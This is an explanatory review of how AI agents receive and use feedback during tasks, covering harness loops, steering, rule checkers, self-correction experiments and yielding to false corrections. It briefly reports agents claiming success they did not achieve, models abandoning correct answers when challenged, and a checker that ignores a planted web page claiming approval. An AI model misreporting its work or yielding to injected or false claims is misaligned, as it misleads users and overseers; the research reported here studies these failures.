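# Correcting AI Agents During a Task with Feedback from Users, Sensors and Rule Checkers

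## How feedback reaches an agent during a task

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by repeatedly choosing an action and receiving the result. People use agents to repair software, search the web, change bookings and plan the movements of robots. A task can take hundreds of steps, and circumstances can change along the way. While an agent is changing a flight booking, for example, the user may spot a mistake or want something different, the last seat may sell, or the agent may attempt something that the airline's rules forbid. Feedback during a task is information about such events that reaches the agent in time for it to act.

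Some of the first language-model planners listed the steps for a robot as if every step would succeed. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) instead turned feedback from cameras and people into sentences and kept adding them to the model's prompt during the task. The model could use this feedback without additional training. Today's agents still take in feedback this way, though the software around the model has become more elaborate.

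### The agent loop

On its own, a language model only produces text. To act, it needs a harness: software that runs its actions and writes the results into the transcript, which is the text the model reads before its next step. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this works in Codex, the coding agent of the AI company OpenAI. Slightly simplified, the steps are:

1. The harness assembles a transcript from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request.
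2. The model reads the transcript and writes a reasoning trace, in which it works through the problem.
3. The model either answers the user or proposes an action. A proposed action is a tool call: the name of a tool plus the inputs for it, such as a command that lists the files in a folder.
4. The harness runs the call and appends the output to the transcript.
5. The model reads the longer transcript and chooses again. The loop ends when it writes an answer with no tool call.

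Physical machines can run on the same loop. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a harness that gathers fresh physical evidence at every turn. The design limits the model to one tool call at a time because the consequences of physical actions are hard to predict.

*Generator-Assistant Stepwise Rollback Framework for Large Language Model Agent* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a compact notation for the loop. After n actions, the transcript is Tₙ = [I, o₀, a₁, o₁, …, aₙ, oₙ], where I is the task description, each a is an action and each o is an observation. The model draws its next action from a probability distribution that depends on the transcript: aₙ₊₁ ~ P(· | Tₙ). When the model receives feedback fₙ, the distribution depends on that too: aₙ₊₁ ~ P(· | fₙ, Tₙ).

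Codex mostly adds to the transcript and rarely edits it. For example, if the user changes the agent's permissions halfway through, the harness appends a message with the new permissions and leaves the old ones in place. This saves computation, because the provider can reuse earlier computation only when the new text begins with an exact copy of the old. It also means that a correction ends up in the same text as what it corrects. Li and colleagues raise a similar concern about an agent's own wrong steps, which stay in the context and can mislead the agent later. An agent may also keep reasoning from a stale state, meaning an earlier state of the world or the request that no longer holds.

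The harness normally only adds to the transcript. But a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a Codex transcript grows too long, the harness replaces it with a shorter version. The model then sees only what that version keeps of the user's early messages.

### A change to the text, with the weights left alone

A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same throughout the task. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) writes a model's behavior as π_θ(· | c), the probabilities it gives to possible outputs when its weights are θ and the text it is given is c. Experience can influence an agent through training, which changes θ, or through the kind of feedback described here, which changes c and which the agent can use at the very next step.

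Feedback given as text in the transcript lasts only as long as that text remains there. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of telling a model that its third step contains an error. The remark redirects that attempt but leaves the model unchanged for future tasks. In a new session, the model will have the same tendencies unless the harness has saved a note and adds it to the new transcript.

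### Users, sensors and rule checkers

Users, the most familiar source of feedback, correct misunderstandings, add conditions or withdraw the request. In experiments, a simulated user (a language model or script) often takes their place. Codex gives each message a role, which indicates how much weight the model should place on its content. User messages rank below the application developer's instructions, so by design a customer cannot overrule the company's policy just by asking.

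A second source of feedback is sensors and other reports of state, such as a robot's camera, a game's score or a database that counts empty seats. Huang and colleagues separated reports on whether the last action had succeeded from descriptions of the scene, which they divided into passive and active. Passive descriptions arrive at every step, while active ones arrive only when the model requests them, so a change goes unreported if the model makes no request.

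The remaining source is the rule checker, a program or model that tests a proposed action against stated rules before the action takes effect. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes a simple kind. The checker reads the relevant database records, compares the proposed call with a written rule, and allows the call or rejects it with a structured reason. It does not change any records or call another model. The checker in *LEANGUARD* (2026) also reads a journal of earlier events, so its rules can refer to what has already happened in the task. It does not accept text in tool outputs as evidence, so a web page stating that a manager has approved a refund would not count as proof of the approval.

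These sources call for different responses. A user's message can change the agent's goal, while a seat count changes only the facts. A refusal may change neither. The customer still wants the refund and the money is still there, but the agent can't issue it the way it tried. The right response may be to try another way, or to stop and explain.

### Three moments of delivery

Feedback can arrive as early as the reasoning trace, before the model has answered. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) describe a two-stage procedure that drops what they call the "frozen world" assumption, that nothing changes while the model thinks. A model M first receives a query q and generates part of its reasoning, r. The researchers then insert an update u, and M continues: M(q, r, u) → (r′, a′), where r′ is the rest of the reasoning and a′ the answer. They call an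 update necessary if it changes the correct answer, since a model could ignore any other update and still be right. The procedure requires control over the model's generation, which companies that sell access to their models often do not offer.

Feedback can also arrive between actions, which is how commercial products commonly handle messages that users send while an agent is working. GitHub's *Steering and queueing* describes two options. A steering message enters the conversation before the next call to the model, while a queued message waits until the agent has finished its current turn. If the agent has already committed to a tool call, steering takes effect only after that call completes. OpenAI's *Mid-turn steering*, which covers the GPT-6 models, explains that an accepted message has joined a queue, but the model has not necessarily acted on it. Steering also does not undo earlier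 actions or cancel tools that have already started.

The last chance to correct an action comes after the agent proposes it and before the harness runs it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users attach their own scripts at this point. A script might look for commands that delete whole folders. When it finds one, it returns a denial, the harness blocks the command, and the model receives the reason. In the experiments in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), the model receives a refusal as an ordinary tool error, in the place where the action's result would have been.

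Feedback from any of the sources can in principle arrive at any of these moments. For instance, a user can approve or reject a proposed action, and a sensor reading can interrupt a chain of reasoning. The timing matters mainly because it determines what the feedback can still prevent.

### What counts as a correction

External feedback is information about the agent's work that comes from outside the model. In unaided self-correction, a model revises its work without any such information. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) calls this "intrinsic self-correction", and it has proved difficult for models. A message from outside counts as external feedback only if it adds information about the work, whoever sends it. If a researcher asks a model to review its answer and look for problems, the revision still counts as unaided because the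 request adds no information about the answer, but telling the model that the answer is wrong is external feedback.

Tayal and colleagues point out that a model can receive accurate external feedback and still misjudge the cause of the problem. For example, an agent might mistake a refusal for a temporary fault and send the same request again.

How easily a mistake can be corrected also depends on whether it is in the agent's text or its actions. An agent can easily replace a recommendation with a better one if nobody has acted on it yet. If the mistake is an action that changes the world, someone has to stop it beforehand or repair the result afterwards, if it can be repaired. What an agent says it did can also differ from what happened. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that reports a flight as booked, when success depends on whether the reservation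 exists in the database.

### An invented example: the travel desk

In this invented example, an agent works at a simulated travel desk with a mock database of flights and tickets. A customer holds a ticket from Oslo to Madrid on Friday and now wants the cheapest flight on Thursday instead. The agent finds three Thursday flights. Flight A costs €95 and has one stop. Flight B is nonstop, costs €130 and has one seat left. Flight C is also nonstop, costs €150 and has nine seats left. The customer bought the Friday ticket, a basic fare, nine days ago for €140, and the desk's rules allow refunds on basic fares only within 24 hours of purchase.

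| Point in the task | What the transcript holds, oldest entry first | What the agent does next |
|---|---|---|
| Before any feedback | Desk rules; request for the cheapest Thursday flight; the search; details of flights A, B and C | Recommends flight A |
| After the customer's correction | All of the above; recommendation of A; correction: the flight must be nonstop | Recommends flight B |
| After the seat reading | All of the above; recommendation of B; customer's acceptance, with a request to refund the Friday ticket in any case; half-finished reasoning about booking B; reading: B has no seats left | Finishes its reasoning, switches to flight C, and proposes a €140 refund of the Friday ticket |
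| After the refusal | All of the above; the rest of the reasoning; the proposed refund; refusal: refund not run, basic fare bought more than 24 hours ago, travel credit allowed | Explains that B is full and the refund is not possible, and offers flight C and travel credit |

The customer's correction arrives between actions, and the agent can follow it without undoing anything because it has only searched and made a suggestion. The seat reading arrives inside the reasoning trace. The harness leaves both seat counts for flight B in the transcript, one seat from the search results and none from the reading. To choose well, the agent has to treat the later count as current, because booking B would mean acting on a stale state.

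The desk's refund tool does not check the 24-hour rule itself, so without the checker's refusal it would have paid out €140 and reported success. That would have been a silent violation, a forbidden action that the environment carries out without reporting an error. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* uses a similar case, the airline setting of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers. According to the policy document in that setting, the booking tool does not check the cancellation rules.

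The checker in the example gives an explained refusal, one that names the broken rule or a remedy. With a bare refusal, the agent would have learned only that the refund had not run, and would have had to work out why from the desk rules at the top of its transcript or by trying something else.

### Why researchers use simulated environments

To find out whether the seat reading made a difference, a researcher needs to know what the agent would have done without it. This is hard to learn at a real travel desk, because nobody can serve the same customer twice under identical conditions. In a simulated environment, which is a software world whose state can be checked and reset, researchers can restore the database, start the same model on the same request, and leave out one message. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) uses the same property in statistics,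 since coding agents, unlike human analysts, are programs that a researcher can reset and replay.

A single pair of runs is not enough, because models choose their outputs partly at random and the agent might have picked flight C anyway. Researchers can run each version k times and compare how often the task ends correctly. The difference in success rates, p(with feedback) − p(without feedback), estimates the effect of the message, with some chance variation remaining. They can also give both versions the same history up to the message, which requires restoring the environment to its state at that point. Li and colleagues do this by resetting the environment and repeating the recorded actions in order, which works as long as the environment responds the same way each time.

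Simulation also lets researchers check the final state instead of relying on the agent's account of it. At the end of the travel example, the database should show a valid Friday ticket, no refund and nine free seats on flight C. Anthropic describes the same approach in WebArena, a test of agents that use websites, where the grader checks that an order exists and not just that a confirmation page appeared. The reliability of these checks depends on how success is defined. In one τ²-bench flight-booking problem, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution, and the grader marked it as a failure.

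Finally, mistakes in a simulated environment do no real harm. A wrongful refund moves no money, and the next reset removes it. Researchers can therefore switch off the rule checker and count how many forbidden refunds go through, which a real airline would be unlikely to allow.

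## Experiments that compare revisions with and without feedback

A simple way to test whether feedback helps is to have a model revise the same answer with and without a comment on it. Most researchers who do this use questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, and a model that only writes text. Such a model is not an agent because it takes no actions, but agents also have to read messages about their work and improve it, which is what these tests measure.

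### Revising without new information

By 2023, several research groups had reported that language models could improve their answers by critiquing them. Huang and colleagues reran some of these experiments in their study of self-correction without outside feedback. A model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and then answered again with the review in its prompt.

The earlier experiments used the answer key to end the loop once the model was right, so the model could not change a correct answer to a wrong one. Under this rule, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on common-sense questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. When Huang and colleagues removed the answer key, the same model fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round of review. The stronger GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 91.5% on grade-school mathematics, and to 89.0% after a second round.

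Some simple arithmetic explains why the stopping rule mattered so much. Suppose a model gets a share p of its answers right at first. A review then turns a wrong answer into a right one with probability r, and a right answer into a wrong one with probability g:

change in accuracy = (1 − p)r − pg

Stopping revision whenever the answer is right sets g to zero, so accuracy cannot fall. If revision continues after right answers, a model that starts with high accuracy has far more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1%, so it must have changed about half of its right answers to wrong ones, and more if it also corrected any wrong answers.

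Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not reliably judge whether their own reasoning was correct. Asking a model to review its answer can also push it toward a different one. In the common-sense test, the wrong options often looked somewhat relevant, which may be why GPT-3.5 switched to them so often.

The researchers also found that some reported gains came from unfair comparisons. In one method, copies of a model debate an answer. With nine responses per question, this method scored 83.0% on the mathematics problems, while taking the most common of nine independent answers scored 88.2%. In a writing task, some requirements had originally appeared only at the review stage. When the researchers added them to the first prompt, the first drafts scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%.

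Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed the research up to May 2024 and came to a similar view. They found no major study in which a model improved on its best first answers to general tasks when it was only prompted to criticize itself. Models could usually revise well when they had reliable feedback, so the main difficulty was producing that feedback. Self-criticism did help on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing one, such as naming politicians born in New York, where the model can check each name separately. Outside tools also helped, such as an interpreter that runs the model's code and returns the errors.

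The survey also warns against crediting feedback for information that the model could have had from the start. If a system searches the web only when it revises, a fair comparison would let it search before its first answer too. Much of the feedback that agents receive during a task was not available when they started, such as a notice that the last seat on a flight has just been sold.

### Reasoning models that check their own work

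Reasoning models often reconsider their answers in long traces, and *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this changes the answer. The researchers collected 3,427 traces from each of eight models on five sets of mathematics problems, and used another model to mark every point where a trace reached a possible answer. In more than 90% of cases, the reasoning after the first answer left it unchanged. Changes from wrong to right usually made up less than 2% of cases.

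Many of the unchanged answers were already right, so the 90% figure doesn't show much on its own. A more informative result is that the text after the first answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. However, the method doesn't count mistakes that a model catches before it reaches any answer, so these models may correct themselves more than the figures suggest.

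*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) examined how two open reasoning models check their work after answering. DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five failed answers, all of which had formatting problems. QwQ corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones.

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows the clearest contrast between revising with and without outside feedback. It tested 34 models on 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including law and the humanities. Each problem had a checklist of about ten requirements, and an answer passed only if it met all of them. Models could revise four times, either unaided or with a message listing the requirements they had missed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 29.5% to 31.3% unaided, the highest final score of any model without feedback, and reached 94.7% with feedback. Also with feedback, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 rose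 from 18.7% to 98.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5 from 27.5% to 79.0%.

These gains come partly from the experiment's design, because the grader used the same checklist that supplied the feedback. When Gemini 2.5 Pro received the complete checklist and had to work out for itself which items it had missed, it reached 75.8%, so it had mostly lacked knowledge of what the answer had to contain. When the researchers disclosed only half of the checklist, models fixed what the feedback mentioned but still struggled with the rest.

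### Planted errors and three levels of feedback

How specific does feedback need to be? Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested this by planting errors in good answers. They started with 500 difficult requests, mostly about software, mathematics and logic, and answers from OpenAI's o3 model. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then damaged each answer in four ways, changing as little as possible:

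- It swapped a cause and its effect, so that raising interest rates caused inflation instead of responding to it.
- It left out a crucial detail. In one example, a database command for deleting inactive accounts lost its condition and would have deleted every account.
- It replaced a name, number or software library with a plausible wrong one.
- It reversed a piece of logic, so that an installation went ahead only if the user was *not* an administrator.

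This produced 2,000 damaged answers. For each one, Gemini 3 Flash also wrote three short comments in the style of a hurried user. One gave the fix, another only described the problem, and the third said only that the answer was wrong. Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then revised the answers with and without a comment. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each revision had dealt with the planted error.

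| Comment given to the reviser | Errors resolved by the larger model | Errors resolved by the smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Only that the answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

For the smaller model, the paper's text reports 77.9% with the fix and 42.7% with no comment, which differs from the figures in its tables. Both sets of figures show a gain of more than 30 points. The smaller model gained more at every level, as expected, because it missed more errors when working alone. It still left about a fifth of the errors in place when the comment included the fix.

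The two weaker kinds of comment were tested on only 400 answers per model. For the larger model, the rate rose from a baseline of 81.7% to 90.9% when the comment described the problem, and to 84.9% when it only said "wrong". For swapped causes and effects, the rate fell from 84.8% to 79.6% when the comment only said "wrong". There were about 100 answers of each type, so this is a difference of about five answers and could be chance.

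The larger model's 86.3% without any comment looks surprisingly high next to the failures that Huang and colleagues reported, but the tasks differed. The larger model was looking for one small error in somebody else's otherwise good answer, while a model reviewing its own reasoning may repeat the misunderstanding that led to the error. Every answer in the test was also damaged, so the model had no right answers to spoil, and p in the formula above was zero.

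Don-Yehiya and colleagues then studied comments by real users in recorded conversations with chatbots. They kept only comments that would improve the answer for anyone with the same question, a little under half. For example, they excluded a comment from a user who asked for a pasta recipe and later added that it had to be vegan. On 1,000 of the remaining cases, the larger model resolved the user's complaint 89% of the time with the comment and 70% without it. For the smaller model, the rates were 53% and 26%.

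The measurements on real comments are much less reliable, however. The researchers compared some of the model judge's decisions with human ones, using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is how often the two agree and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. κ was 0.81 for the planted errors, which is strong agreement, but only 0.24 for the real comments. If pₑ were 50%, a κ of 0.24 would mean they agreed on 62% of cases. Real complaints are often vague, and a revision can do what the user asked without being correct. The result points in the same direction as the planted-error test, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

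### Why model judges preferred the uncorrected answer

Researchers often evaluate revisions by showing a model two of them and asking which is better. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues did this, feedback appeared to make the revisions worse. For the larger reviser on planted errors, Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred the revision made without feedback in 37.8% of pairs and the one made with feedback in 27.2%, and called the rest ties. On real comments, it preferred the revision made without feedback by a wider margin, 55.4% to 32.5%.

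Preferring the revision without feedback can be reasonable if both versions fixed the error, so the researchers looked at pairs in which only the revision with feedback had fixed it. On planted errors, the judge chose the larger model's corrected answer just 54.6% of the time. On real comments, it chose the corrected answer 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one, though these figures depend on the same unreliable decisions about which complaints were resolved.

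When planted errors were the only difference between two answers, the judge chose the original over the damaged copy at least 96.6% of the time. It was less reliable when the answers also differed in other ways. Revisions made with feedback more often changed the content, while those made without it more often changed tone, length or layout, and the judge seems to have favored the more polished answers.

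The researchers also suspected that judges overlook errors they could not have fixed themselves. To check, they had Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of revisions by the smaller model. Gemini chose the corrected version 87.7% of the time when it had been able to fix the same error unaided, and 72.2% of the time when it had needed feedback. This fits the argument from the self-correction debate that finding an error takes much of the same knowledge as avoiding it.

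Liu, Zhang and Choi found in 2025 that answers rewritten with user feedback scored worse than answers rewritten from scratch. Don-Yehiya and colleagues think that the scoring bias caused this result and that the feedback was useful. Tests of agents in simulated environments can avoid this bias by checking the environment's final state.

### Feedback or just another attempt?

A model that receives feedback also gets another attempt, which may improve its answer even without the feedback. Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) separated these two effects in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* They tested thirteen open models on competition mathematics, programming, language puzzles and visual puzzles, with up to ten attempts per problem. In some runs, a "teacher" model provided comments. In others, the model commented on its own work or just tried again with its earlier attempts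 in view.

On the mathematics problems, retrying without feedback raised accuracy by 20.7 points. Retrying with the model's own comments raised it by 24.7 points, and with comments from the best available teacher by 36.9. Across the four tasks, retrying alone produced 43% to 56% of the gain from the best teacher's comments. Without the retry-only comparison, researchers would attribute the whole gain to feedback.

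Even these figures somewhat overstate performance both with and without feedback. The run ended as soon as a checker found a right answer, so the models that merely retried could not replace a right answer with a wrong one, a protection that Huang and colleagues had criticized. The "best" teacher was chosen for each student model based on the results.

The choice of student mattered more than the choice of teacher. Some models solved many problems at the first attempt but made poor use of comments afterwards. For instance, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B began ahead of Google's Gemma 4 31B on three of the four tasks, but Gemma usually gained much more and finished ahead. An agent's score on ordinary tests may therefore be a poor guide to how well users can correct it.

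In *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), small programming models that were shown their own failed program solved fewer problems than models that started again without it. Adding facts from a checker closed the gap but gave no improvement over a fresh attempt, so the feedback helped mainly by undoing the harm of showing the old code.

More detailed feedback doesn't always help either. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on puzzles that require a sequence of moves. GPT-5 in reasoning mode solved 68% of them with one prompt style and the most helpful feedback, but with another prompt style, its success rate fell steadily as the feedback became more informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro did as well when it could save its progress and try again as it did with any type of feedback.

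### Feedback Friction

If a teacher knows the answer and gives good hints, a capable model should eventually solve almost everything. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, found that models stopped well short of this. Their experiment worked as follows:

1. A solver model answered a question.
2. If the answer was wrong, a helper model received the correct answer, the full worked solution where one existed, and all of the solver's earlier attempts.
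3. The helper explained what had gone wrong. A filter replaced the final answer with a mask if the helper gave it away.
4. The solver tried again with the whole history in view, for up to ten rounds.

The solvers were three of Meta's Llama models and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended reasoning. The helper was OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. The nine tasks included competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, trivia and multiplication.

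With good hints, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, which was 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. On the science questions it reached 96.5%, a gain of 10.6 points. But progress slowed sharply after two to four rounds. Compared with an ideal solver that used all the feedback it received, even the best solvers were 15 to 25% less accurate on the AIME and 3 to 8% less accurate on the science questions. The AIME set has only 30 problems, so the gap there is roughly five to seven problems.

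The researchers then had another model, o4-mini, classify the problems that Claude still got wrong, and human reviewers agreed with 96% of the labels they checked. Claude had failed to follow clear and accurate feedback on 62.8% to 100% of these problems, depending on the task and the version of Claude. Most of the other errors came from poor feedback.

The results on multiple-choice questions are especially puzzling because solvers often kept returning to the same one or two options after the helper had told them these were wrong. A solver with ten attempts and four options needs no hints, because it can rule out each option that fails.

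Jiang and colleagues tested several explanations:

- **Confidence.** Solvers that gave their first answer a higher probability were no more likely to stay wrong.
- **Familiarity.** Questions about well-known people and things, measured by Wikipedia page views, showed no consistent difference.
- **Length of the reasoning.** Problems that needed more steps were hardly more prone to the effect.
- **Unusually hard questions.** Different models got stuck on different questions.

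The experiments also tested two ways to stop the solvers from repeating wrong answers. Making the outputs more random as the rounds went on had little effect, since the solvers mostly found new wrong answers. Generating 25 answers at a time and discarding any that had already failed worked better, but accuracy still stayed below the target.

"Resistance" may be too strong a word for some of these failures. A solver may accept a hint that withholds the answer but lack the skill to work out the rest. No solver scored above 20% on base-16 multiplication, and lack of skill seems a likely reason. In other cases, the solver had some grounds for its answer. When asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, Llama 4 Scout chose wheat and mentioned the plant breeder Norman Borlaug. The helper hinted that a different crop came first, without naming it, and the solver chose wheat again.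 The researchers count this as resistance, though a historian might well agree with the solver.

*Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026) found the same general pattern in newer models, using a similar arrangement with GPT-5 and three Gemini 2.5 models. The teacher could see the solution or the results of hidden tests, but it gave away the answer in only about 0.3% of cases. Larger models made better use of the teacher's comments, and GPT-5 generally gained more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every model still left many hard problems unsolved after several rounds.

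Klissarov and colleagues also show that training can reduce the problem. They rewarded Gemini 2.5 Flash for reaching the right answer in conversations with a teacher. It then nearly matched the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on a difficult mathematics test, and it also improved on programming and puzzles that were not part of the training. Trained models were more likely to change their first answer than untrained models, which tended to repeat it.

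*RefineBench* seems to contradict these findings, since many models there exceeded 90% with feedback. They probably did so because the feedback was easier to use. A missed checklist item specifies what the answer must contain, while a hint in *Feedback Friction* leaves the model to find the answer. A user's correction at a travel desk, such as "It has to be nonstop," is usually closer to a checklist item because it specifies exactly what to change.

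### When the feedback is wrong

In nearly all of these experiments, feedback arrived only when the answer was wrong, so the best policy was to accept every correction. Real users misremember things and sensors fail, so an agent that always accepts corrections could be easy to mislead even though it would do very well in most of these tests.

The same concern applies to training. In the conversations that Klissarov and colleagues used, the teacher commented only after the student gave a wrong answer. A model trained this way could learn to treat any comment as a sign that it has made a mistake. They found that training made the model better at using true feedback, but because the teacher was always right, they couldn't test whether the model also became more likely to give up a right answer when challenged.

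*Are You Sure?* (2023) found that accuracy dropped when a user challenged a model's answer. Older models also abandoned right answers in tests by Huang and colleagues, whose review requests never claimed that the answer was wrong. In the first round on grade-school mathematics, GPT-4 must have changed at least 4% of its right answers to wrong ones, and Meta's Llama 2 at least 30%. The wording of the request made a big difference. Llama 2's accuracy fell from 62.0% to 43.5% when it was asked to report any serious problems, but only to 58.0% when it was asked to verify the answer and explain.

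*Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026) describes a more direct test. Models worked on mathematics and science questions for up to 20 rounds and were told either that every answer was correct or that every answer was incorrect, regardless of whether this was true. Under constant praise, the best accuracy on the 2025 AIME was 90.0% in one set of runs and 73.3% in another. However, these scores come from the best of the 20 rounds, so the models could have abandoned many right answers in later rounds without lowering the scores.

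False feedback can also come from a well-informed source. In *Feedback Friction*, poor hints accounted for between 25% and 31% of Claude's remaining errors on trivia and on a broad test of academic knowledge, although the helper had the correct answers. In one case, a homeowner had missed two insurance payments before a fire. The correct answer was that the insurer's duty to pay did not expressly depend on those payments, but the helper kept suggesting that it did, which led the solver away from the answer.

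The trade-off between accepting true corrections and resisting false ones can be written by extending the earlier formula. Let t be the share of wrong answers that users correct, and f the share of right answers that they wrongly dispute:

change in accuracy = (1 − p)tr − pfg

An agent that yields easily has a high r, which is good, and a high g, which is bad. A stubborn agent has a low r and a low g. The table compares two invented agents that are right 90% of the time before any feedback. The yielding agent makes good use of 90% of true corrections and gives in to 50% of false ones. For the stubborn agent, the figures are 60% and 10%. In both columns, users correct 80% of the agent's mistakes.

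| | Users dispute 5% of right answers | Users dispute 20% of right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Yielding agent | +5.0 points | −1.8 points |
| Stubborn agent | +4.4 points | +3.0 points |

Which agent is better depends on how reliable the feedback is and how good the agent is to begin with. As p rises, there are fewer mistakes to fix and more right answers to lose, so a more capable agent has more reason to be careful about changing its answers. But an agent can also be too cautious, as when models interrupted in the middle of their reasoning sometimes doubt genuine updates.

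One way to improve the balance is to filter the feedback before the agent reads it. Li and colleagues did this in simulated shopping and household tasks, where an assistant model reviewed an agent's steps and could send the agent back to an earlier step. They measured the assistant's confidence by the average probability of the tokens in its comment, and discarded comments that scored below 0.93. The agents succeeded more often with this filter than without it. The researchers chose the threshold by trying different values on the same kinds of task, so it may not suit others. The filter can also let through wrong comments, because a model can be confident in its mistakes.

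Unlike the models in most of these tests, an agent can check whether a correction is right. If a customer insists that a flight still has seats, the agent can search again before it accepts or rejects the correction. A false reading from the search tool is harder to catch because the agent needs a second source. When a customer makes a false claim about a ticket, a rule checker can compare the claim with the airline's records, so the outcome no longer depends on how easily the customer can persuade the model.

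## Does recording a failed move make the agent less likely to repeat it?

After an action fails, the harness normally leaves it in the transcript and adds an error message, which should steer the agent away from repeating it. But language models also tend to copy recent text in their context, and the transcript now contains the failed action word for word.

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires in Games*, measured the combined effect in small language models, using positions from Connect Four, Othello and Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), where a program can determine exactly whether a move fails. Recording a failed move made the models more likely to repeat some moves and less likely to repeat others, depending mainly on how likely the model already was to make the move.

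### Corrective gain

Suppose a model playing Connect Four chooses column 4, which is full. The harness writes the move into the transcript, adds a message that the column is full, shows the same board again and asks for another move. To find out what this record does, Gumaan compared how probable the failed move was before the attempt and after the harness had recorded the failure. The difference is the corrective gain, G:

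G = log P(failed move, before the attempt) − log P(failed move, after the record)

If G is positive, the record made the move less likely, as intended. If G is negative, the record backfired.

G uses natural logarithms, so its unit is the nat. A difference of one nat means a probability changed by a factor of e, or about 2.72. For example, if the probability of choosing column 4 rises from 10% to 40%, G is ln 0.10 − ln 0.40, or about −1.39 nats. Some moves take several tokens to write, and dividing G by the number of tokens makes moves of different lengths easier to compare.

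A third measurement separates the effect of copying from the effect of the message. Here the transcript contains the same move, but the harness replies only "Move received." Let P₀ be the probability before the attempt, Pₙ the probability after this neutral reply, and P_f the probability after the failure message. Adding and subtracting log Pₙ gives:

−G = log P_f − log P₀ = (log Pₙ − log P₀) + (log P_f − log Pₙ)

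The first bracket, the copying term, measures how much the move's presence in the transcript changes the probability of repeating it. The second, the meaning term, measures the added effect of reporting that the move failed. In the invented example, if the neutral reply alone raised the probability from 10% to 38%, the copying term would be ln(0.38/0.10) = 1.34 and the meaning term ln(0.40/0.38) = 0.05. An effective failure message would make the meaning term strongly negative.

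### Mistakes the researcher chose

The eight models in the main experiment were very small, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters (weights). To give every model the same mistakes, Gumaan made most of the failed moves by altering a correct one, such as by switching to a neighboring column, and chose the rest at random.

On average, recording a failed move made it about four times as likely per token (G = −1.38 nats per token; e^1.38 ≈ 4). The copying term was +1.34, and the meaning term was +0.04, too small to distinguish from zero. So telling the models that the move had failed had about the same effect as telling them that the harness had received it.

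Many of these moves started out very unlikely, so the fourfold increase made less practical difference than its size suggests. Gumaan also checked greedy decoding, in which a model always writes its most probable next token. The models would have chosen the failing move in 12% of cases before the attempt and in 23% after the failure was recorded.

The effect also varied widely between models. Recording a failed move clearly made it more likely in four of the eight models, and three more showed a less clear effect in the same direction. In Llama-3.2-1B, the record made failed moves less likely (G = +0.66). The largest increase by far was in Qwen3-0.6B (G = −5.45). Without that model, the average calculated from the paper's figures would be about −0.70, which corresponds to a doubling.

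The type of failure also seemed to matter. For illegal moves, G was −1.61 nats per token. Gumaan also tested legal moves that lose, such as a Connect Four move that lets the opponent win immediately or a Sokoban push that makes the puzzle unsolvable. For these, G was only −0.39, and the data were consistent with no effect. There were just 23 such positions, and G had opposite signs in the two games (−0.84 in Connect Four and +0.23 in Sokoban).

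The prompt's format can also change the result. Gumaan tested two default models from RAGEN, a framework for training models on games through trial and error, before any of that training. On Sokoban in RAGEN's own format, recording an illegal move made the smaller model about 8 times as likely to choose that move, and the larger model about 45 times as likely. The smaller model had shown no clear increase on Sokoban in its usual chat format.

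### The models' own mistakes

In real play, an agent's failed moves are ones it chose, but the models would hardly ever have chosen most of the moves in the main experiment. Gumaan therefore ran a second test for each model, using the failing move that the model ranked highest, provided it was among the model's top three choices.

The result reversed, with G at +1.34 nats per token, so the record cut the failed move's probability to about a quarter of its earlier value. (This figure matches the copying term above by coincidence.) Under greedy decoding, the models would have chosen these moves in 66% of cases before the attempt and in 32% after the record.

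The move's earlier probability explains most of the difference. Across both kinds of mistake, a move that was one nat more likely before the attempt was only 0.18 nats more likely after the record. With a as a constant, this relationship is roughly:

log P_f ≈ a + 0.18 log P₀

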